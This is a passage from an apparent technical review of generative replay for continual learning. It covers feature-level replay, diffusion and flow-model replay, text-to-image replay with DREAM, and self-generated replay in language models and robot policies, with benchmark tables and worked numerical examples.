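| RAVDESS | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| MMI | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| BAUM-1 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The episodic memory did much better on all three data sets, whereas the semantic memory had done better on CORe50. The semantic memory did poorly on MMI and BAUM-1, which an average of the two scores would hide. One person's expressions look far more alike than a cup and a pair of scissors, and Churamani (2020), in *Continual Learning for Affective Computing*, notes that the features learned for them overlap considerably. The semantic memory is more compact, so it may lose small differences between expressions that the episodic memory keeps.

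The experiments compared CLIFER with GDM without replay, GDM with its usual replay, and an ordinary classifier retrained for each new class. One test covered only the expressions seen so far, and the other covered all six from the start. Both kinds of replay improved on plain GDM, and CLIFER did best on average in both tests. The imagined faces are an advantage in the second test because a system that has never received an example labelled "angry" cannot give that answer.

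Churamani and Gunes also tried six orders of the expressions, each starting with a different one, and found that the order made a statistically significant difference in the test on all six expressions. Starting with the neutral face worked best on average. Churamani suggests this may be because a neutral face gives the system a baseline from which the other expressions differ clearly, and because it leaves fewer traces in the imagined images than, for example, a smile would. The main experiments then used an order that began with the neutral face, so the scores above come from conditions more favourable than a robot would usually meet, because it cannot usually choose which expression a person will show first.

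The tests also left out people for whom the data sets lacked any of the six expressions. Using one model for several people in turn, which would test whether learning a new face damages the memory of an old one, was left for future work.

### Are individual objects easier to forget than categories?

The *CVPR 2020 Continual Learning in Computer Vision Competition* (2020) scored CORe50 on its 50 objects instead of its ten categories because classifying individual objects is harder. However, a task that is harder to learn is not necessarily easier to forget. In Parisi and colleagues' experiment, sequential learning without replay reduced category accuracy more than instance accuracy.

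Networks can forget individual objects. In *Continual Learning of Object Instances*, Parshotam and Kilickaya (2020) trained networks to tell one car from another, using three large data sets and five existing continual learning methods, and found catastrophic forgetting. Normalising the loss and using synthetic data both reduced it.

Kowadlo, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) provide a more direct test in *Expanding continual few-shot learning benchmarks to include recognition of specific instances*. A network sees 20 images of the same class, divided into groups that arrive one after another, and later has to identify which of the 20 it is being shown. They compare a network that trains on each group alone with one that also replays stored images from recent groups. The table shows the results on small photographs. Its second column gives the accuracy of a hypothetical network that remembers the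 last group perfectly and nothing else.

| Groups | Only the last group remembered | No replay | Stored-example replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups of 10 | 50% | 44.3% | 70.0% |
| 4 groups of 5 | 25% | 23.2% | 63.5% |
| 10 groups of 2 | 10% | 13.6% | 71.3% |
| 20 groups of 1 | 5% | 6.7% | 66.9% |

The results without replay are close to those of the hypothetical network, so forgetting was almost complete. Forgetting was less severe on handwritten characters, where the network without replay scored between 40% and 48% however the images were grouped, and replay raised this to between 79% and 96%. Kowadlo and colleagues also tested class recognition and found that replay helped with both tasks, but especially with instances. Santhakumar and Kasaei found the opposite. The results may differ because of what the systems replayed, since a stored image preserves the details that distinguish one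 object from another, while GDM's units average over similar frames.

Kowadlo and colleagues also tested a prototype network, which learns a good set of features beforehand and then stops learning. It recognises an image by comparing its features with those of the 20 reference images, and it cannot forget because nothing in it changes. On undamaged images, it scored about 92% on the characters and 99.7% on the photographs. It was more accurate than the network with replay in every case except the characters in two groups of ten, where replay reached 96.4%. This test was easier than recognising an object in CORe50, because the network saw exactly the same image again, without a new angle or background. When Kowadlo and colleagues covered much of the image or added heavy noise, the network with replay was often more accurate. Fixed features can be enough to recognise an object that looks the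 same as before, but continued training may be worth the risk of forgetting when the object's appearance changes.

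## Replaying internal features instead of images

In the same study that showed a small amount of replay is enough to protect a network on split MNIST, van de Ven and colleagues found two harder tests on which plain generative replay broke down. One was permuted MNIST with 100 tasks instead of the usual ten or fewer. The network had to name the digit without being told which rearrangement of the pixels had been applied. Generative replay beat synaptic intelligence (SI) over the first ten tasks, but its accuracy fell rapidly after about 15, and by the hundredth task the generator would have recopied the first task's images 99 times.

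The other test was split CIFAR-100, again with ten tasks of ten classes. When the network was told at test time which task each image came from, EWC, SI and learning without forgetting prevented almost all of the forgetting, but generative replay did worse than no protection. In the class-incremental setting, all four methods failed. The VAE generated only shapeless blurs, and training a solver on them did more harm than good.

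A stronger generator might have produced better photographs, but such generators take a lot of computation to train and sample from, and they are hard to train on one task after another. Van de Ven and colleagues kept the VAE and made five changes to the system, four of them inspired by the brain. They called the result brain-inspired replay.

### The five changes

Van de Ven and colleagues merged the solver and the generator into one network by adding a classification layer to the last hidden layer of the VAE's encoder. The encoder then serves as the solver, and the decoder's feedback connections generate replay. Van de Ven and Tolias (2018) had introduced this design in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* to save time, because training a separate generator made generative replay take about twice as long as SI.

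Each class gets its own region of the code. In a standard VAE, the codes for all classes share one normal distribution centred on zero, so there is no way to ask for a wolf. Brain-inspired replay gives each class c a normal distribution with its own mean m and standard deviation s for each of the code's 100 numbers, and learns these values during training. For a real image of class c, the penalty on the code becomes

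½ Σ [((μⱼ − mⱼ)² + σⱼ²)/sⱼ² − 1 − log(σⱼ²/sⱼ²)]

With m = 0 and s = 1, this is the penalty of the standard VAE.

Context gates switch off a fixed, randomly chosen set of decoder units for each class (or for each task, on permuted MNIST). If the gates switch off half of the units in every layer, each class uses only a quarter of the weights between hidden layers, because a weight is used only when the units at both ends are on. Learning to generate a new class then changes only about a quarter of the weights that any one old class relies on. An earlier method put such gates in the solver, which therefore needed the task label at test time. Gates in the decoder avoid this problem because the network classifies images without using the decoder, and the class is always specified when it generates.

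Five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as edges and textures, convert each photograph into 1,024 numbers. For replay, the decoder generates these hidden features instead of images. Van de Ven and colleagues first trained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs of other classes, and then froze them.

Finally, soft targets replace hard labels, which matters more when the samples are poor.

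### One replayed sample

With N tasks so far, the whole network trains on

loss = (1/N) · (C + G on new data) + (1 − 1/N) · (D + G on replayed data)

C is the usual classification loss, and D is the loss on soft targets. G is the generative loss, which is the sum of the reconstruction error Σ(hᵢ − ĥᵢ)² and the penalty on the code. Here hᵢ is a feature and ĥᵢ is the decoder's reconstruction of it.

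For example, while the network learns its sixth group of ten CIFAR-100 classes, a copy of it frozen at the end of the fifth task supplies the replayed features.

1. The system picks one of the 50 old classes at random, for example "wolf".
2. It draws a code of 100 numbers from the copy's distribution for wolves.
3. The copy's decoder, with the gates for "wolf" closed, turns the code into 1,024 features.
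4. The copy's upper layers classify these features. If they look partly like a fox's, the soft targets include some probability for "fox", even though the system asked for a wolf.
5. The features enter the current network just above the convolutional layers. The network classifies them, which gives D, and reconstructs them, which gives G.
6. The system averages the losses over 256 such samples and gives the result a weight of 5/6. The loss on 256 new photographs gets the remaining 1/6. The update changes only the layers above the convolutional ones.

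The decoder still learns old classes from its own output, so copying errors can build up in the features as they do in images.

### What the changes achieved

On permuted MNIST, brain-inspired replay outperformed SI throughout the 100-task sequence. Combining the two methods raised average accuracy to 90.4%, compared with about 82% reported for SI alone in an earlier study. Because this network had no convolutional layers, it did not use internal replay, so the other four changes were enough to fix the problem with long sequences.

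On split CIFAR-100, when the learner was told which task each image belonged to, the new method prevented nearly all forgetting and outperformed EWC, SI and learning without forgetting. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (Van de Ven, Li and Tolias, 2021) gives exact figures for the class-incremental setting with the same pretrained layers. It also reports a test on the ten categories of CORe50, introduced two at a time, using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The learner saw each video frame only once.

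| Method | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7.96% | 18.65% |
| SI | 8.43% | 18.69% |
| Plain generative replay | 9.22% | – |
| Brain-inspired replay | 21.51% | 60.40% |
| Brain-inspired replay with SI | 34.38% | 62.68% |
| Joint training | 54.08% | 71.85% |

On CIFAR-100, brain-inspired replay with SI closed 57% of the gap between no protection and joint training. Without SI, it closed only 29%, and a much simpler method without replay did slightly better. That method lets only the current task's classes compete with one another during training, and it scored 23.68%.

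SI barely helps by itself here, but it adds 13 points when combined with replay. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that the two methods fail for different reasons. Replay depends on a generator that captures enough of the old classes, while SI depends on identifying which weights matter. SI may also help the generator directly by keeping the decoder's weights closer to values that produced good features.

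To see which changes mattered, they added each one to plain generative replay and removed each one from the full system. Internal replay had the largest effect. No single change was sufficient on permuted MNIST or class-incremental CIFAR-100, and all were necessary except merging the two networks, which mainly saved computation. (Undoing the merger in the version with SI lowered accuracy slightly, from 34.4% to 33.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 90.4% to 89.2% on permuted MNIST.) The changes also helped more together than the sum of their separate gains, and class-specific codes and context gates did little on their own. When the system was told which task it was doing, CIFAR-100 was easy enough that it could do without any one of the changes.

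### Why features are easier to replay, and what that requires

Two photographs of wolves can differ in almost every pixel, so when a VAE blends a wolf facing left with one facing right, the result is blurry. The convolutional layers remove some of this variation, so a blend of the two wolves' features may still resemble a wolf's features. The measurements fit this explanation. Van de Ven and colleagues passed generated images and generated features through the same evaluation network and found that the full system's samples were more realistic and more varied than those of plain generative replay. Much of the improvement came from internal replay. Pretraining alone cannot explain the improvement, because every method in the CIFAR-100 comparison used the pretrained layers.

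Replayed features are useful only while the layers below them stay nearly the same. Suppose the early layers just multiply their input by 1, and cats produce a feature of about 2 and dogs a feature of about 4. The solver places its boundary at 3. If a new task changes the multiplier to 1.5, real cats produce 3 and real dogs produce 6. Replay still presents cats as 2 and dogs as 4, so the boundary stays at 3, which is now the value for real cats. The loss on replayed data remains low, so nothing in training reveals the problem. Replayed images would have passed through the changed layers, and the solver would have trained on the new feature values.

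Freezing the early layers is the simplest solution. Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues (2019) instead slowed learning in all the layers below the replay point and let the layers above learn at full speed. They replayed stored features rather than generated ones, and their system could learn on a smartphone in nearly real time. *Generative Feature Replay for Class Incremental Learning* (2020) lets the early layers keep learning but adds a loss that keeps their features close to those of the previous version. Both approaches allow the early layers some adaptation but leave some mismatch between old and new features.

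### Less forgetting but lower initial accuracy

In *Teaching AI to Remember*, Kim (2025) tested internal replay on class-incremental CIFAR-100. Kim trained brain-inspired replay with and without internal replay, and with and without SI, and measured accuracy on each task just after the network had learned it and again at the end.

Internal replay reduced forgetting, and the version that combined it with SI forgot least. The other three versions still forgot drastically. But the order was reversed for accuracy just after learning, with the combined version doing worst and the version with neither method doing best. Kim concludes that internal replay and SI both interfere with learning new tasks.

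That may be partly true, since SI is designed to resist changes to the weights. However, forgetting also raises initial accuracy in this setting, because a network that has forgotten its old classes in effect chooses among the ten newest instead of up to 100. The unprotected network's average of 7.96% implies about 80% accuracy on the last ten classes if it gets everything else wrong, while joint training averages 54% across all classes. A network that had forgotten nothing could therefore easily score 25 points lower on the newest task than one that had forgotten everything else. Kim's measurements do not separate this effect from a real loss of plasticity.

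Kim also used the silhouette score to measure how well the activity in an upper layer separated the test images into groups. This score approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. It was near 0 for all four versions. The paper's abstract attributes the overlap to internal replay, but the results do not support this, because the groups also overlapped in the versions without internal replay. The overlap helps explain why accuracy is low even in the best version, since a classifier has difficulty telling apart classes with overlapping features.

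Kim also found that internal replay gave lower reconstruction errors and a better statistical fit to the data. This result is hard to interpret because the internal replay model reconstructed features while the other model reconstructed pixels. Van de Ven and colleagues had warned against using these measures to compare models of different kinds of input.

### Latent Generative Replay for facial expressions

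A robot that learns its users' facial expressions may have little memory for storing images of faces and a slow processor for generating them. In *Latent Generative Replay for Resource-Efficient Continual Learning of Facial Expressions*, Stoychev, Churamani and Gunes (2022) addressed both problems by generating internal features instead of images.

Their system has a frozen lower network that converts a face into a short list of features, a generator that learns to produce such features, and a trainable upper network that classifies the expression. The old upper network can give the generated features either hard labels or soft targets. In *Continual Facial Expression Recognition*, Churamani, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2023) later included the method in a benchmark with eight expressions, presented either in pairs with task labels or one at a time without them.

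Stoychev and colleagues adapted existing replay methods to generate features instead of images. They report that this significantly reduced the use of memory and other resources on three face datasets (CK+, RAF-DB and AffectNet) without lowering performance.

Replaying features takes less computation than replaying images because it skips parts of the network. In van de Ven and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, an image generator needs five extra layers to turn features into pixels, and each generated image must then pass back through the five convolutional layers. Judging by the layer sizes, skipping both reduces the multiplications needed to generate and classify one sample from about 27 million to about 13 million. The reduction should be greater for larger images. ResNet-18 reduces the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph to 512 features, so a feature generator has about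 300 times fewer outputs to produce than an image generator.

The device still has to hold the frozen network, the generator and a copy of the old models, and it has to retrain the generator for each new task. For a small number of low-resolution faces, storing the images could use fewer computing resources.

### Newer ways to generate features

Later work has improved on brain-inspired replay, but not by enough to solve class-incremental learning. *Class-Incremental Learning Using Generative Experience Replay Based on Time-aware Regularization* (2023) reran the method on CIFAR-100 and reached 21.01% accuracy, close to the earlier 21.51%. Using loss weights that change over time raised this to 24.16%. The change improved accuracy on old tasks but lowered it on the current one.

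*Looking through the past* (2023) traces part of the loss to the generated features, which the encoder converts back into codes that lie far from those of real features. A system designed to reduce this mismatch beat brain-inspired replay with SI on CIFAR-100 and on mini-ImageNet, which has larger photographs. With 26 tasks on mini-ImageNet, it scored 48.94% against 43.78%. These figures are not comparable with the 34% above because they are averages over all stages of training and the first task contained half of the 100 classes.

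Generated features may be most useful as examples of what the new classes are not. *Generative Negative Replay* reports that generated data usually do not improve accuracy on the old classes but do help as negative examples for the new ones. A crude imitation of a wolf may help the network tell wolves from buses even if it is too poor to help tell wolves from foxes.

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 replace the neural generator with a simpler statistical model of each class. As in FearNet, the system can leave the model of an old class unchanged, which avoids repeated copying.

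- *Generative Binary Memory* (2025) converts features into strings of zeros and ones. It describes each class by a few sets of probabilities, one probability per position, and draws new strings from them. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.9% over the previous best method.
- *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* describes each class by several typical points, each with a spread around it, in the features of a frozen network trained on ImageNet.
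- Xu and Krawczyk (2026) also replay prototypes, but design the method to tolerate gradual changes in the features. It ended with an accuracy of 52.7% on 100 ImageNet classes and 35.8% on TinyImageNet.

*Autoencoder-Based Hybrid Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) stores compressed codes of individual real examples and decodes them for replay. The codes take up at most about a tenth of the memory that the images would, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

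### Replay in Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network can generate features without a decoder. Its connections work equally in both directions, and its units adjust to one another until they settle into a low-energy state. In the simplest version, the energy is −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where sᵢ is the activity of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. Cook, Sassatelli and colleagues (2026) used such a network as both solver and generator in *Generative Replay for Equilibrium Propagation*.

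Equilibrium propagation trains the network by comparing two settled states. In one, the input units are fixed to an example and the other units settle freely. In the other, the training also pulls the output units slightly towards the correct answer. Each weight changes according to how the product of the activities of the two units it connects differs between the states. The rule uses only information available at the two ends of a connection, which suits low-power analogue hardware.

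To generate replay, a frozen copy of the network starts from a random state with no units fixed and settles into features and a label together. Adding noise or stopping early makes the samples more varied. A network trained with ordinary equilibrium propagation can't generate replay this way, because its input units are always fixed during training and it never learns which inputs are plausible. Cook and colleagues therefore left 10% of the input units free and trained the network to restore their correct values. This reduced the accuracy of joint training on CIFAR-10 from 82.7% to 75.9%.

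Tests of the method used the class-incremental setting, with pixels for MNIST and features from a frozen ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The separate VAE in the comparison follows the design of Latent Generative Replay.

| Method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.4% | 21.9% |
| Replay from a separate VAE | 74.8% | 50.5% |
| Replay from the Hopfield network itself | 75.3% | 56.1% |
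| Stored-example replay | 85.6% | 76.6% |
| Joint training | 91.7% | 82.7% |

The Hopfield network did slightly better than the VAE without needing a second model. The images it generated for MNIST rarely looked like digits, yet replaying them raised accuracy by 56 points. On CIFAR-10, final accuracy with either generator was more than 25 points below joint training, even though the generators only had to produce features. The abstract gives 64% for the Hopfield network on split CIFAR-10, but the results give 56.1%.

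### Dependence on pretrained features

Cook and colleagues' results changed far more when they replaced the feature extractor. An extractor trained on CIFAR-10 itself raised the Hopfield network's accuracy on split CIFAR-10 from 56.1% to 83.4%. On ten ImageNet classes, with an extractor already trained on those classes, the network reached 72.6% with no protection against forgetting and 77.4% with replay. Most of what the network had to retain was in the extractor's layers, which were fixed during training.

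Good frozen features also help methods without replay. In van de Ven and colleagues' 2021 comparison, streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) stored only each class's mean features and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. It scored 44.49% on CIFAR-100, ten points above brain-inspired replay with SI, and 70.80% on CORe50, just below joint training. A high score on frozen features is therefore weak evidence for replay unless the comparison includes a simple classifier such as SLDA.

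The same study shows how much information the generated features lose. Van de Ven and colleagues trained a separate VAE on the real features of each CIFAR-100 class, so no generator had to relearn old classes from its own samples. A classifier trained from scratch on only the generated features reached 33.84% accuracy, compared with 54.08% for joint training on real features. When they instead assigned each image to the class whose VAE fitted it best, the same VAEs reached 49.55%. The VAEs had therefore captured much of what distinguished the classes, but the classifier could learn only part of it from their samples.

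Frozen layers also limit the joint-training accuracy used as the reference. The 54% for CIFAR-100 comes from a small network whose convolutional layers were trained on only ten other classes. The 2023 rerun of brain-inspired replay lists 80.4% for joint training with ResNet-18. ResNet-18 is a different, larger network, so freezing does not explain the whole difference. Still, a method can come close to joint training on frozen features and remain far below what a network could reach by learning its own features.

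Feature replay has increasingly relied on larger pretrained models. Frascaroli describes a method that uses VAEs to generate replay in the feature space of CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions and can classify many images before it learns any of the tasks. This is practical for ordinary photographs, but a suitable extractor may not exist for other kinds of data. Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledge that their network's frozen early layers probably limit what it can learn about images unlike natural photographs, and that internal replay still has to be tested on inputs other than images. If the frozen layers discard the detail that separates two new classes, replay in later layers cannot restore it.

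## Diffusion models, language models and robot world models as generators

A large pretrained model can also serve as the generator. Because a strong generator makes better copies, its samples may stay accurate through more rounds of retraining, and replay then preserves what the system learned from its tasks. If the model could already produce the old material before the first task, it may not need retraining at all. In that case the knowledge came from pretraining, so the same method could fail on material that the pretraining data did not cover.

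### Retraining a diffusion model on its own images

A diffusion model learns by removing noise from images. In training, the system mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first noise level to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing but noise remains. A network learns to predict the noise from x_t and t. Its prediction ε̂ also gives an estimate of the clean image:

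x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is 1 and ᾱ_t is 0.64. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, its estimate of the clean pixel is (1 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.575. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeats this kind of correction, moving to a slightly lower noise level each time.

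A diffusion model needs a full pass through its network for each denoising step, whereas a VAE or GAN needs only one pass per image. In the tenth task of class-incremental CIFAR-100, replaying 500 images for each of the 90 old classes means generating 45,000 images. At 50 steps per image, that is 2.25 million passes before the solver starts training.

A classifier can steer the sampler. At each step, the system estimates the clean image, measures the classifier's error ℓ for a chosen class y, and adds the gradient of that error to the predicted noise:

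ε̂′ = ε̂ + s · ∇ℓ(classifier(x̂₀), y)

The sampler subtracts the predicted noise, so the image moves in the direction that makes class y more likely. The constant s sets the strength of this guidance. *DDGR* (2023) applied this idea to generative replay. In earlier systems, information passed only from the generator to the solver, but in DDGR the solver also guides the generator, partly to counter the drift caused by retraining a generator on its own samples.

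*GUIDE* (Cywiński, Deja and colleagues, 2024) steers the images towards the new classes instead. A diffusion model generates an image of an old class, such as a goldfish, while at each step the current solver pushes the image towards whichever new class it most resembles. The diffusion model has never seen the new class, so the result is still a goldfish, but perhaps on a snowy background if the new class is "snowmobile". Such images lie near the boundary between old and new classes, where forgetting is most likely.

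The table gives average accuracy in the class-incremental setting.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet100, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.95% | 9.12% | 13.49% |
| VAE replay | 28.23% | 10.04% | 9.54% |
| Diffusion replay, unguided | 59.00% | 15.90% | 23.92% |
| DDGR | 43.69% | 15.99% | 25.59% |
| GUIDE | 64.47% | 26.13% | 39.07% |
| Joint training | 93.14% | 72.32% | 66.85% |

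Replacing the VAE with a diffusion model doubled accuracy on CIFAR-10 but added only six points on CIFAR-100. DDGR did no better than unguided diffusion replay on CIFAR-100 and worse on CIFAR-10. GUIDE improved on both, which suggests that the choice of samples matters as well as their quality. But even with GUIDE, accuracy on earlier CIFAR-100 tasks fell by an average of about 60 points after the network had learned them.

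These diffusion models learned the old classes first from the task data and then from their own samples, so replay accounts for whatever they retained. Doan et al. (2023) state in *Class-Prototype Conditional Diffusion Model with Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* that diffusion generators, like VAEs and GANs, still forget, and that their image quality declines from task to task.

### Replaying the generation path instead of finished images

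Masip and colleagues had the new diffusion model match the old one's noise predictions. This reduced the damage from poor samples, but the method still had to generate complete images. *Trajectory Replay* (Palma, Jones and colleagues, 2026) avoids completing the images.

The generator is a flow model, which is closely related to a diffusion model. It learns a velocity for every point x and time t, and moves a sample along these velocities from noise at t = 0 to an image at t = 1. For a real image x₁ and a noise sample x₀, training uses points on the straight line between them, x = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, where the target velocity is x₁ − x₀.

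To learn a new task, the system trains on two kinds of example:

1. For the new data, it uses real images and the straight-line targets above.
2. For the old data, it picks a random time t, starts the frozen old model from noise and runs it only as far as t. The new model then learns to match the old model's velocity at that point.

Since t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the old model runs half of the path on average. If a complete image takes 20 steps, a replay example takes about 10, plus one more to compute the target velocity. Inaccurate steps also do less harm than in ordinary replay, where their errors end up in the images that the new model learns to reproduce. Here they only change the point on the path where the two models are compared, and the old model's velocity is still a correct target there.

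The loss gives the old data a weight of λ and the new data 1 − λ. Palma and colleagues prove that the best possible velocity at each point is

v = [λ·p_old·v_old + (1 − λ)·p_new·v_new] / [λ·p_old + (1 − λ)·p_new]

where p_old and p_new are the densities of the two sets of paths at that point. Suppose λ is ½, the old paths are three times as dense as the new ones, and the velocities are 2 and −2. The best velocity is then (3 × 2 − 1 × 2)/4 = 1. A model with these velocities generates old and new data in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. Setting λ = k/(k + 1) after k tasks gives every task an equal share.

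Palma and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception distance, where lower is better. The table shows results after five tasks each on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and after three on ImageNet-100. The tuned versions use a λ chosen separately for each update.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 64.6 | 51.2 | 103.4 |
| Replay of finished images, equal shares | 63.9 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
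| Replay of finished images, tuned | 35.0 | 43.3 | 88.4 |
| Matching old noise predictions | 25.5 | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| Trajectory replay, equal shares | 22.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 |
| Trajectory replay, tuned | 21.1 | 31.4 | 70.0 |
| Joint training | 12.5 | 25.9 | 50.7 |

Tuning requires validation images from the old tasks, which a learner without stored data would not have. With equal shares, trajectory replay is still far better than replaying finished images, but on CIFAR-10 it only ties with the older method of matching noise predictions. Although the path is halved, trajectory replay reduces total computation by a factor of only 1.22 to 1.65, because training the new model also takes time.

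Another version trains a second network to predict the average velocity between two times, so the old model can jump to t in one or four steps. Image quality stayed about the same for trajectory replay on most tests, but replay of finished images often got worse with these large jumps.

On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the model learned its first task from that task's data alone, so the old images survived through replay. The ImageNet-100 model worked in the compressed image code of Stable Diffusion, a pretrained text-to-image model, so part of the image quality came from Stable Diffusion's frozen decoder. The method also worked on microscope images of cells from three experiments done weeks apart with different staining and imaging conditions. On the oldest experiment, the distance was about 40 with trajectory replay and 71 with ordinary replay. None of these evaluations tested how well a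 solver would learn from the replay.

### Leaving a text-to-image model frozen

A pretrained text-to-image model can generate images of an old class from the class's name. Because it isn't trained on the tasks, its images don't get worse as the number of tasks grows. *Class-Incremental Learning using Diffusion Model for Distillation and Replay* (2023) used Stable Diffusion this way. Earlier methods had used real images from other data sets, often without labels, whereas Stable Diffusion could supply images of the old classes.

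The model generates its own version of a class rather than the one in the training data, so the word "crane" could produce birds when the old class was machines. *DR.WILSS* (2026) includes a check for such mistakes in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. The old solver labels each generated image, and if the expected classes are missing, the system generates the image again from new random noise, up to four times. It then keeps the last image even if some classes are still missing.

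Replay images need more than correct content, however. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) describes DREAM, a system that generates replay images with Qwen-Image, a recent text-to-image model. While a class is new, a second model writes detailed captions of its real images, covering colour, pose and background. DREAM stores these captions and later uses them to generate new images.

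On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, training directly on these images gave 33.27% accuracy, compared with 24.72% without protection against forgetting and 70.45% for joint training. These figures are averages over all stages of training, so they are higher than final accuracy would be. The solver could still tell apart classes within one task, but when it had to choose among all the classes, it assigned most real images of old classes to the newest task.

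Zverev and colleagues' experiment did not settle whether solvers rely on the difference between real and generated images. The errors in DREAM's baseline are much more direct evidence that they do.

Suppose the solver uses two features. The first is −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, and the second is −5 for generated images and 5 for real ones. Cats are an old class, so the solver trains on generated cats at (−1, −5) and real dogs at (1, 5). A real cat at test time is at (−1, 5), which is closer to the real dogs (a distance of 2) than to the generated cats (a distance of 10).

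DREAM also generates images of the new classes, so it can average the features of real dogs and of generated dogs, which gives (1, 5) and (1, −5). It then subtracts the first average from all real features and the second from all generated features. Real and generated cats both move to (−2, 0), and dogs move to (0, 0).

Real features differ in more ways than this, so DREAM also finds the directions in which real images of a new class differ most consistently from generated ones. It combines these directions across classes and shrinks the features by 80% along the five main ones. An additional loss pulls generated and real features towards the same class averages.

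Subtracting the averages raised accuracy from 33.27% to 41.02%, and adding the shrinking step raised it to 67.69%. The complete system reached 69.73%, less than a percentage point below joint training. Removing the five directions entirely, instead of shrinking them by 80%, lowered accuracy to 56.92%, presumably because they also carry information about the classes.

Using a better generator improved accuracy very little. The complete system still reached 68.84% with the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5, and without the correction both generators gave about 33%. Accuracy also changed little with the number of tasks, at 71.55% for five tasks and 68.48% for 20, as hoped for a generator that is never retrained.

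DREAM still needed replay because its solver started from random weights and would otherwise have forgotten old classes. But the information about what those classes looked like came mainly from Qwen-Image's pretraining, and the captions added details from the original images. The classes in CIFAR-100 are everyday things such as animals and vehicles, so these results provide little evidence about classes that the generator could not already produce, such as defects in a particular factory's parts. Most of the competing methods had no large pretrained generator, which partly explains DREAM's lead over them.

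### Language models that write their own training examples

A language model can be both the generator and the solver. This removes the need for a second model, but forgetting then damages both functions at once, so the model has to generate its replay examples before it trains on the new task. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning for Generative AI* that generative models have to retain more than classifiers do. A classifier has to keep the boundaries between its classes, whereas a language model has to keep a distribution of coherent text. For example, fine-tuning a general model on mathematics may improve its mathematics but weaken other abilities.

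In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2020) introduced self-generated replay for a pretrained language model, GPT-2. They wrote every task as a context, a question and an answer.

1. The model trains on each example in two ways. It learns to give the answer when shown the context and question, and it learns to write the entire example from nothing but a start marker.
2. When a new task arrives, the model receives the start marker repeatedly and writes examples of the old tasks. The system discards any without exactly one marker between question and answer.
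3. The model trains on the new examples and its own old ones together.

After five very different language tasks, performance was only 2–3% worse than with joint training. The number of generated examples was a fixed fraction of the number of new ones, for instance a fifth. This can leave too few examples of the oldest tasks, as in image replay without class labels. With a fraction of one fifth and tasks of equal size, the first task's share of the generated examples could fall to 1/216 after the fourth task. A separate start marker for each task prevents this, because the system can then generate the same number of examples for each earlier task.

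LAMOL's generator changes with every task, so its errors can build up. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) instead used the original model, from before any of the tasks, as the generator. Given a few examples of an old task, it generates more like them. The newest model then revises the answers, since it has learned the task and the original model has not. Finally, the system selects a varied set of good examples for replay.

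This method matched or outperformed replay of real examples, used less data and preserved the models' general abilities. The original model serves as a frozen generator, and the newest model labels its output, as the old solver did in earlier methods. The inputs are therefore not copied repeatedly from model to model, but the answers are, so a mistake that the newest model has picked up can pass into the next round. The method also needs a few examples to show the original model, so it still depends on some stored or handwritten data.

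The more recent result in *Forgetting in Language Models*, where self-written text worked nearly as well as real data, points the same way.

Pretraining contributes more to this success on some tasks than on others. A pretrained model can write film reviews or encyclopaedia-style questions before it trains on the task, so the generated inputs for these tasks come mostly from pretraining. Replay from the fine-tuned model has to supply the required form of the answers and any facts that appeared only in the task. A harder test would use tasks whose inputs are unlike anything in the pretraining text, such as a company's internal fault codes.

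### Why robot trajectories are harder to replay

A robot usually learns a task from demonstrations. Each demonstration is a trajectory, a sequence of states (the robot's sensor readings) and the actions taken in them. The robot's policy is the network that turns states into actions. It is usually trained by behaviour cloning, which reduces the squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrated one.

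Replay for a policy has to cover the whole trajectory, because the policy must get through every step to complete a task. If it forgets 5% of the steps, it may fail every time, whereas a classifier that forgets 5% of its images loses about 5% of its accuracy. *t-DGR* (Yue, Liu and Stone, 2024) develops a method for replaying whole trajectories, and *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (Yue, 2025) gives a fuller account of the problem.

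Small errors accumulate when a model generates a first state and then predicts each state from the last. If each prediction has a 1% chance of leaving the correct path, a trajectory of 200 steps has a 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87% chance of leaving it at some point, and the later states may be useless.

Another approach generates separate states at random, as generative replay does with images. Errors don't accumulate, but the samples may miss some parts of the trajectory. If all 200 steps are equally likely, it takes about 1,180 samples on average to get every step at least once. A generator that favours some steps would need more.

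In t-DGR, the generator takes a trajectory step number as input. It generates a state for step 1, another for step 2 and so on, and the old policy labels each with an action. Consecutive states may not fit together, since it samples each one separately. This doesn't matter for behaviour cloning, which trains on one state and action at a time.

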